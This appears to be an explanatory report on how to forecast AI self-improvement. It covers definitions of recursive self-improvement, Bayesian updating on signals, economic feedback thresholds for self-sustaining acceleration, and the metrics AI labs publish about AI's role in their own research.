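# Evidence That Would Raise or Lower Forecasts of AI Self-Improvement

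## What is being forecast and how evidence changes a forecast

AI self-improvement is the contribution that AI systems make to the research behind later, more capable AI systems. It ranges from fixing bugs in the code for an experiment to a system choosing the research direction, running the experiments and building its successor entirely on its own. AI companies now work somewhere between the two. Some forecasters expect AI progress to become self-accelerating, while others expect useful but fairly mundane gains, roughly like those engineers have always got from better software tools.

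Developers train a modern AI model by passing a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, as do the many trial runs researchers use to test ideas before committing to them. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and responding to the result of each step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models.

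*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) is a report from a closed workshop hosted in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It divides research work by job title. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and assemble datasets. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which projects get compute. According to the report, much of AI's value so far has been in engineering, above all in coding.

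### Four claims under one name

All this is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people use the term for quite different things. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from better models to better research, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth or for fully autonomous development. The two researchers stopped using it as a technical term. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, one of them, Cunningham (2026), reviewed nearly thirty publications since 1965 and found that most of the competing terms were coined once and never reused.

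Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish four claims. The weakest is that AI helps AI research. This creates a feedback loop, in which better AI improves something that makes the next AI better. Most technologies have such loops, and the evidence for one in AI is clear. A machine learning researcher at the CSET workshop said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company described generating about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by hand.

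A much stronger claim is that AI could do all of the research, making improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, without human help and at the same cost. People might still keep their research jobs for years after that because of regulation or slow adoption. The definitions that Cunningham collected include two earlier stages from Ajeya Cotra. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when machines can just barely keep it producing with no people in it, and "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. An announcement that a model has built its successor unaided might only mean that AI has reached adequacy.

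The next outcome being forecast is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. The condition about inputs matters because companies have been adding staff and chips very quickly, so a year of faster progress is not enough to show that AI caused it. Whether the acceleration happens depends on whether each gain in capability raises the next one strongly enough to pass a numerical threshold.

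The last claim is that capability grows without limit in finite time. Economists distinguish this from mere acceleration. Suppose AI capability first doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The intervals add up to 24 months, by which time capability has doubled infinitely often. If the doublings instead take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by one, two, three, four and so on), growth still speeds up without end, but the intervals add up to more than any finite period, so capability is finite on every date. No physical process reaches infinity, so the strict claim is a statement about equations. "Intelligence explosion" is ordinarily used more loosely. GovAI's policy paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term to mean that years of AI progress fit into months or less, which is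 compatible with an acceleration that later stops.

Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the next. AI may help greatly with coding without helping researchers choose what to try. Even if AI could do everything a researcher does, each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, while people still do some indispensable part of the work. An acceleration can also be brief. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs on chips is now 50% efficient, it can be improved by at most a factor of two. They also consider an acceleration limited to the skills that improve algorithms, with little change in the broader abilities that matter to the economy.

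### Good's argument and the step it skips

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

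Every step of Good's argument except the last follows from the definition. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. The argument also needs a premise about how design ability grows with intelligence and how quickly the design problem gets harder. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed one that looks measurable. His "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham quotes, holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

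One reason to doubt this comes from earlier economic research cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms likewise do not find that past discoveries make new ones easy enough to produce acceleration on their own. But unlike a better seed variety, a better AI model can be used to do further research in its own field, in as many copies as the company has chips to run. This feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

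Because of the gap in Good's argument, his conclusion is a forecast rather than a deduction, though it may still be true. GovAI's paper argues that preliminary evidence points to feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper's signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also concede that hardware limits, hard-to-automate work or diminishing returns could stop the process. The two researchers at METR considered similar obstacles, did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

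### How far a signal should move a forecast

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a self-sustaining acceleration beginning by some date. She picks a signal that she thinks is 60% likely to appear if the acceleration is coming and 20% likely to appear if it is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

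She can work out her new forecast by counting 100 equally likely futures. The acceleration happens in 20 of them, and the signal appears in 12 of those. The signal also appears in 16 of the 80 futures without the acceleration. If she sees the signal, she is in one of 28 futures, 12 of which contain the acceleration, so her forecast rises from 20% to 43%. If the date for the signal passes without it, she is in one of the other 72, 8 of which contain the acceleration, so her forecast falls to 11%. Working in odds is quicker. The signal is three times as likely with the acceleration as without it, so seeing it multiplies her odds of 1 to 4 by 3, giving 3 to 4, or 43%.

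Suppose instead that the signal is a claim from a company with something to gain, and that the company would make that claim 45% of the time even if no acceleration were coming.

| Who reports the signal | Chance if the acceleration is coming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested source | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% | 11% |
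| An interested party | 60% | 45% | 1.33 | 25% | 15% |

The second row applies even if nobody lies, as long as the company chooses which figures to collect and when to publish them. Toner and colleagues note that outsiders depend almost entirely on voluntary and patchy releases, and that companies may share selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Evidence from an interested source still carries some information, but it raises the forecast by five points rather than twenty-three, and a reader who forgets the second column will treat the two cases alike.

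A biographical extract in Gizmodo describes Good as a Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a personal probability and revises it as data come in. He gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn if evidence turned up. Likewise, a forecaster who gives an intelligence explosion a probability of zero can't update on any evidence, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A forecaster at 100% can't update either.

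Forecasters need to choose a signal before they look at the data. Otherwise they can't estimate the chance of seeing it if no acceleration is coming, and that chance is usually higher than people expect. Suppose there are fifty independent statistics about AI research, and each has a 5% chance of a startling jump in a year when no acceleration is coming. The chance that at least one of them jumps is then 92%, so a jump that someone finds by searching afterwards is almost no evidence of acceleration.

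If seeing the signal would raise the forecast, not seeing it must lower it. The forecaster gives the signal a 28% chance of appearing and a 72% chance of not appearing, and her two possible new forecasts, weighted by those chances, average to the 20% she started with. Anyone who plans to raise their forecast if the signal appears but leave it unchanged otherwise should already have a higher forecast. The signal's absence is informative only if there is a deadline and a place where it would show. If a company never committed to publishing a figure, its failure to publish one is weak evidence either way.

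Finally, the forecaster must not count one signal twice. Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research in August 2026 with only high-level supervision appears in GovAI's paper and again in InfoCom's article about that paper. If she treated the two reports as independent and multiplied her odds by 3 for each, she would arrive at 69% instead of the correct 43%. Partial overlap is harder to catch than plain repetition. A coding benchmark, a count of merged code and a survey of programmers may all rise because models have become good at writing code, in which case the second and third add much less evidence than the first.

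### The objection that data will not settle it

All of this assumes that forecasters can agree on the two probabilities in the ratio, but Toner and colleagues report that they often cannot. Workshop participants with strong views fell into two clusters, one expecting rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, the other expecting slower progress and a plateau with AI still less capable than people in some key areas. Participants in each cluster relied on assumptions that let them explain contrary evidence as temporary.

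One example from the workshop was the trouble that models then had with operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer and thought scores would catch up once the tools improved. In the other example, the evidence seems to favor fast progress. The share of research tasks that AI can do keeps rising, and the fast side expects each newly automated task to speed up the automation of the rest. The slow side answers that the tasks being automated first are unusually easy to describe and grade, so quick progress on them only brings the next obstacle sooner. If progress has not yet slowed, there may be no such obstacle, or its effects may not have begun.

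The Substack writer elsiejang1, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of science: a prediction always rests on background assumptions, so a failed prediction never shows which assumption was wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, he again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

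In the worked example, the two sides disagree about the second column, the chance of seeing the signal without an acceleration. The first forecaster put it at 20%, but a sceptic who thinks easy tasks are always solved first may put it at 55%. After seeing the signal, the sceptic raises the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 21%. Both have calculated correctly, yet they now disagree more than they did before the evidence. More data of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement.

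Someone who blames the tools for an AI's poor computer use is also predicting that better tools will bring rapid improvement. If the tools get better and the scores stay flat, that explanation fails. Le Verrier's unseen planets were respectable proposals because astronomers could look for them. When someone makes an assumption to explain away contrary evidence, forecasters can write it down, along with what would be seen, and by when, if it were true.

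The workshop report also describes four scenarios for automation. In the "explosion" scenario, AI's boost to research productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, and bottlenecks are overcome as they appear. In the "fizzle" scenario, automation advances just as far, but research yields too little to keep the improvements compounding. The third scenario is named after Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that speeding up one part of a system helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If AI makes half the research work a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes only about twice as fast. In the "expanding pie" scenario, people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

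| Picture | Share of existing tasks done by AI | Pace of AI progress | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises towards all | Keeps speeding up | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | Rises | Levels off early | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Rises, then stops | Held to the speed of the unautomated tasks | The same hard tasks throughout |
| Expanding pie | Rises | Possibly very fast | New kinds of task keep appearing |

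A rising share of automated tasks fits every row, at least for some years, so its likelihood ratio for a self-sustaining acceleration is modest. The pace of progress separates the rows much better, provided the measurement accounts for growth in compute and staff. One candidate measure on Toner and colleagues' list is how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of training performance changes over time. The last column of the table also helps separate the rows. It would favour Amdahl's law if researchers at the leading companies were still doing the same few things after several generations of models, and the expanding pie if their work kept changing into something nobody had listed before.

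Some observations would directly test the assumptions each side uses to defend its forecast. The slow side argues that AI succeeds where a task is tidy. If that is right, AI is unlikely to succeed reliably on messy tasks, which have vague instructions, changing circumstances and no simple test of the result. Companies would also be unlikely to shift experimental compute from experiments designed by people to experiments designed by AI, since that would mean trusting AI's judgement with their scarcest resource. A bottleneck that outlasted both better tools and several new models would damage the fast side's case.

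The objection still applies to timing. Toner and colleagues arrange research skills as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to forming ideas and setting strategy, and when they wrote they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. Full automation requires those rungs, and data on them may arrive only shortly before full automation does. As a partial remedy, they propose tracking how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. Figures on how companies use AI internally come later than benchmark results, and changes in hiring may come later still, because a company can sideline its researchers before it stops employing them.

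## How strong the feedback must be

Cunningham and colleagues used a single number to weigh AI's help with research against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The number must exceed 1 for an acceleration to sustain itself, and they made a rough attempt to estimate it.

### The loop and its condition

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed to train an equally good AI system, efficiency doubles. By one simple measure, efficiency had risen 700-fold by 2026. That measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

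In the economists' model, research effort is a single total that combines human researchers, AI researchers running on inference compute, and the compute used for trial runs. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which gives the developer a more capable AI system for the same training compute. The more capable system then adds to research effort.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. A self-sustaining acceleration requires that

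return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort goes up by 1% and stays there. It already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

To see why the threshold is 1, suppose the product is 0.5 and a company hires enough people to raise efficiency by 1% in the long run. The resulting better AI systems add enough research effort to raise efficiency by another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, until the total settles at 2%. The feedback doubles the gain from hiring, but progress still slows once the company stops adding people and chips. If the product is above 1, each round of gains is bigger than the last, and progress speeds up without new hiring.

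In symbols, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, R is research effort, C is capability, and ε(Y, X) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X. The growth rate of efficiency is Ȧ/A, so growth speeds up only if a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1%. A rise in A affects Ȧ directly, because past discoveries change the difficulty of the next one, and also through more capable AI. Adding the two effects gives

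ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, R) × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing by what remains on the right gives

[ε(Ȧ, R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The expression in square brackets is the return to research. The division is valid only if the direct effect is below 1, and studies of past software progress suggest that it is.

### Putting numbers in

Economists can estimate the return to research from two growth rates. If efficiency has grown steadily while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of research, and the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled each year. They assume that research effort also tripled, because staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips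 grew about 3.3-fold. These rates give a return of 1. The growth of effort should strictly be an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of company spending, but the economists do not have those shares.

To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Across past models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points, or 6.5 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute. The economists assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute does, so they set this factor at 6.5. The figure depends on the index's scale, but a different scale would change the response of research effort to capability in the opposite proportion, leaving the product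 of the two the same.

They have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with capability, so they leave it as an unknown, x. The condition 1 × x × 6.5 > 1 holds if x is above 0.154, which means that each ECI point must add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching its researchers to the newer model made their research about 15% more productive.

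Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to grow by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or nearly twelvefold.

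If x is 9%, the product is 0.56. When researchers raise efficiency by 10%, capability rises by about 0.6 of a point, which raises research effort by 5.5% and eventually raises efficiency by another 5.5%. Feedback this strong, if it held steady, would multiply the long-run effect of hiring by about 2.3, but it would not sustain an acceleration.

The economists also suggest estimating the missing factor from spending. If companies spend their money where it does the most good, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers indicates how much those researchers matter. The missing factor is that share multiplied by γ, which measures how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more copies of the same AI. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.3, companies would need to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the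 threshold, while at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

This makes the threshold look further away, but γ is a weak estimate. It comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of AI. Two of the economists, writing for METR, describe the whole calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from capability to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part.

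### How easily the verdict flips

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is one of several estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list a tenfold yearly gain, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If that is right and nothing else changes, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% a point, so the same 9% now exceeds it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given score, would put the threshold near 4%.

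This reversal is hard to trust because the fourfold uplift is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even with efficiency growing tenfold a year, the true uplift would have to be above about 3.2 times for the reversal to hold.

A more serious problem is that staff output is only part of research effort. The economists cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model, and compute is much of the rest. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. Over 16 points, that is 3% a point, which is too low under either estimate of efficiency growth.

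Research inputs have probably grown faster as well. If they grow more than about 3.7-fold a year, the 9% fails again even if efficiency grows tenfold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include compute for serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to research inputs. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown, but growth that fast would matter even for a small part of the budget. A fair test would compare efficiency and inputs over the same years.

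| Assumptions | Return to research | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures, with a fourfold uplift | 1.0 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, research inputs fourfold | 1.7 | 9% | 0.94 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, true uplift is twofold | 2.1 | 4% | 0.59 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, staff are a third of research effort | 2.1 | 3% | 0.39 |
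| Original growth rates, whole uplift came in the last 8 points | 1.0 | 17% | 1.13 |

The last row shows how the 9% figure could instead be too low. It is an average over more than a year of AI releases, but the condition depends on the gain from the next point. Most of the gain so far may have come from recent coding tools, with early ones adding very little. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine of the 16 points, the current rate would be right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the rate to be rising, since GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as a research tool far more than GPT-2 improved on GPT-1.

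The factor of 6.5 is doubtful too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments on the period's main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues accept, based on this work, that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. If new methods reach their full effect only when developers also add compute, they will raise capability on fixed compute by less than the formula assumes. If the increase were half as large as assumed, the threshold would double to about 31% a point.

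The economists can reply that companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning them. If compute stopped growing, the companies would have a reason to look for methods that work on small runs, as university groups already do. Nobody has yet seen a leading company try this for long.

### Cheaper AI researchers and better ones

Earlier work avoided the uncertain link by assuming that AI already does all the research. If AI then runs twice as efficiently, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so only the return to research has to exceed 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the return probably does exceed 1, because software had been improving faster than the number of researchers had been growing. Cunningham and colleagues'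 estimate of exactly 1 would put fully automated research on the borderline.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that adding up AI researchers in this way assumes enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students could match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much work a unit of compute does on them.

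With a fixed number of chips and staff, AI progress can accelerate only if AI takes on new tasks and needs less computing power to run, and both happen fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace. The company has to spread the same chips over more work if AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for running costs and for the range of tasks AI can do, and both must exceed 1. The return for running costs is 1.07, which is the natural-log growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) divided by the growth rate of research staff (0.86 a year). The return for the range of tasks is 3.45 and relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research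 work that still needs people, according to Tadepalli's estimate of how work is spread over short and long tasks. AI is therefore taking on new tasks easily fast enough, but running costs are falling only just fast enough.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible range of each estimate, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out limits on experimental compute, which could stop an acceleration even when both conditions hold.

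Tadepalli's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56, because feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough later. Their figure describes feedback while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli considers what eventually happens if AI keeps taking over the remaining work at the recent rate.

### Growth spurts

Any of the factors can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which would probably make progress come in spurts.

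Suppose that training an AI system costs 100 units, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times cheaper, the total falls to 55 and overall efficiency rises by 82%. A second tenfold improvement lowers the total to 50.5 and raises overall efficiency by only 9%, even if it was just as hard to find. This is an example of Amdahl's law, since the process that AI can't improve now accounts for most of the total. At the start, making the first process 1% more efficient raised overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the two tenfold improvements, it raises overall efficiency by only about 0.01%, so the feedback has almost stopped.

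The loop recovers if AI begins to improve the other process. Observers could therefore see a real acceleration, a stall, and then another acceleration, none of which would show what happens in the long run. A natural limit on how far a process can improve has a similar effect.

AI should help most where researchers can check a result cheaply, for example in making a trained model run faster. New model designs are harder to check, because testing one properly may take an expensive training run. Researchers at METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a small public project whose contributors compete to shorten a training run. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents made their first gains for much less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve came from a single run on one task, but it has the shape we would expect to see during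 a short-lived spurt of progress.

To tell a temporary speed-up from lasting acceleration, a company could check which parts of development AI has improved and how much of the total cost those parts still account for. If most of the cost has moved to parts where AI doesn't help, a recent speed-up should count as only weak evidence of lasting acceleration.

### A threshold crossed without a visible speed-up

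Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same contest with a "reproduction number", much like the one epidemiologists use for whether each infection leads to more than one other. It is

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. When it is below 1, the effect dies away. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related condition. His main addition is to account for the time an improvement takes to produce better research.

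Because of this delay, crossing the threshold may produce no visible change. Suppose R has just reached 1.1. At the baseline pace of progress in Burtsev's scenarios, and with half a year for each improvement to feed back, a small lead over the previous trend would take nearly 90 years to double, which is too slow to see in a chart of benchmark scores. The acceleration becomes visible only if R rises well above 1 or the pace of research increases.

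Progress can also be fast without R exceeding 1. In the basic model, adding researchers and chips speeds up the feedback but also uses up the easy ideas faster, and R stays the same. A steep benchmark curve, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence on its own about whether R exceeds 1.

Even feedback below the threshold can change dates a lot. Without feedback, AI in one of Burtsev's scenarios reaches a level he labels artificial general intelligence after 24 years, and a much higher level after 96. With feedback that never comes close to the threshold, it reaches the first level less than three years sooner and the second 22 years sooner. In another scenario, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and then falls back, and the wait for general intelligence drops by almost half, to 13 years. Burtsev chose these strengths of feedback as illustrations, and there are no data yet to establish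 which is realistic. Still, the scenarios show that a forecaster shouldn't treat an R of 0.95 as fundamentally different from an R of 1.05.

The delay also limits how fast progress can accelerate. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back, a lead can at most double every six months, however many chips the company has. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this delay the generation time and shows that capability can't grow to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Large gains are possible without that, but the shortest practical time to build, train and test a successor would probably end any period of faster-than-exponential growth.

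Burtsev's model also covers companies that learn from one another. If two companies would each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each also picks up gains from the other at a strength of 0.4, the number for the pair is 1.1. Measurements inside a single company, like the Anthropic figures above, could miss an acceleration that depends on published papers, shared tools and staff who change employers.

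### Which measurements would move a forecast most

One of the most useful results would be a comparison of how fast algorithmic efficiency and research inputs grew at the same companies over the same period. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, while knowing all the simulations' other inputs together would remove 24%. An acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, roughly below 1.9-fold a year, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth, roughly above 3.6-fold. These rates refer to the inference compute needed for a fixed level of performance, so a company would have to report that as well as training efficiency. Fast efficiency progress would be much weaker evidence of an acceleration if research inputs had grown just as fast.

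Tadepalli's ranking partly reflects his method, since he derives the growth in AI's share of research from time horizons. For anyone who doubts that time horizons on test tasks carry over to real research, how strongly research effort responds to capability matters at least as much. A direct test would give comparable research teams the same compute but AI systems of different strength, and measure their research progress. Two systems one ECI point apart would be too similar, because chance differences between teams could easily hide the gap between 9% and 15%. With systems seven points apart, the teams with the stronger one should make about 1.8 times as much progress if the true figure is 9% a point, and about 2.9 times as much at the threshold. If the true figure is 3%, as it would be if AI only speeds up staff, the ratio would be about 1.2.

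A result near 2.9 in several kinds of research would justify raising the forecast a lot, and a result near 1.2 would justify lowering it a lot. Code counts and engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work would not justify either change, because neither measures how much research the whole organisation gets done with its limited compute.

The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers would be easier to obtain than the result of a direct test, because no company would have to run an experiment. If the return to research is 1 and γ has its highest value, the product is only about 0.1 at a share of 5%, but close to 1 at 50%. Because γ is so uncertain, this share should change a forecast less than a direct test would.

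Any of these measurements would be much more informative if repeated for each new generation of AI. A gain that rose from 3% to 6% to 12% per point over three generations would be more worrying than a single reading of 12%, because the next generation could well cross the threshold while benchmark scores were still following their old trend.

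## What AI laboratories measure about their own research

AI companies mostly don't publish the measurements that would change forecasts the most. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of code and agent hours, which are easy to collect but only loosely connected to progress. They also report how often AI succeeds at research tasks and how much more their employees think they get done with AI. Estimates of how fast the models are improving are closest to what forecasters want to know, but are the hardest to make.

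Most of the figures come from two company documents, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set itself this goal the previous autumn, with a September deadline. Meeting it is therefore better evidence than a milestone picked afterwards, although OpenAI also wrote the definition and took the measurements itself.

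### Code, agent hours and money

Anthropic tracks how many lines of code enter its production codebase and how many of them its model Claude wrote. Claude's share was over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

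The 80% share is compatible with no gain, since engineers could spend all the time they save by typing less on checking Claude's code. The eightfold rise is stronger evidence of a gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher speaking for himself rather than METR, calculates that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. For example, if 1% more code raises research output by a third of a percent, eight times as much code doubles it, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But if half the new lines are padding, useful code has increased only fourfold, and research output rises to about 1.6 times its old level.

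Some of the extra code also does work that people would never have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would not have paid anyone to spend four years on these fixes, so we shouldn't value them as four years of research.

OpenAI divides the total running time of all the agents in its research organisation by the working time of the people there. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. By mid-August, the ratio had reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day. Many of these hours run in parallel, and they include the hours of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. If a researcher gives one problem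 to four agents and keeps only the best answer, the hours quadruple but the number of answers kept does not increase.

Anthropic released similar figures on 16 October in a study of its own workforce. Agent hours overtook human hours in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees direct in person were running for six times as many hours as those employees worked. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) notes that agent hours count time spent computing and using tools, whether or not the result was useful. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 22% of interactive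 sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. If people already have this little time to respond, starting more agents may mostly increase the number left waiting.

Spending is slightly better evidence, because the lab could use the chips for something else. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher by agent use was using over $600 of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth were using over $7,000. These figures are based on the prices that outside customers pay, not OpenAI's costs, and they also rise when an agent takes more steps to reach the same answer.

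Counting experiments is a more direct way to measure research. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was highest in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. However, OpenAI's available compute also grew a lot over that period, and researchers with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. The count would be more useful if OpenAI also published its available compute and the size of a typical experiment.

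### What kind of research AI does

None of these totals distinguishes repairing a script from choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a list of tasks for making that distinction. O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague for tracking automation. One task in that entry is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

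Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating. The heading for running training and tests, for instance, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping the hardware working, and keeping the service to customers reliable. The list separates two parts of a task where AI might automate them at very different times.

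OpenAI used this list to sort the output of its coding agents, which it measures in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. Every category grew between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output.

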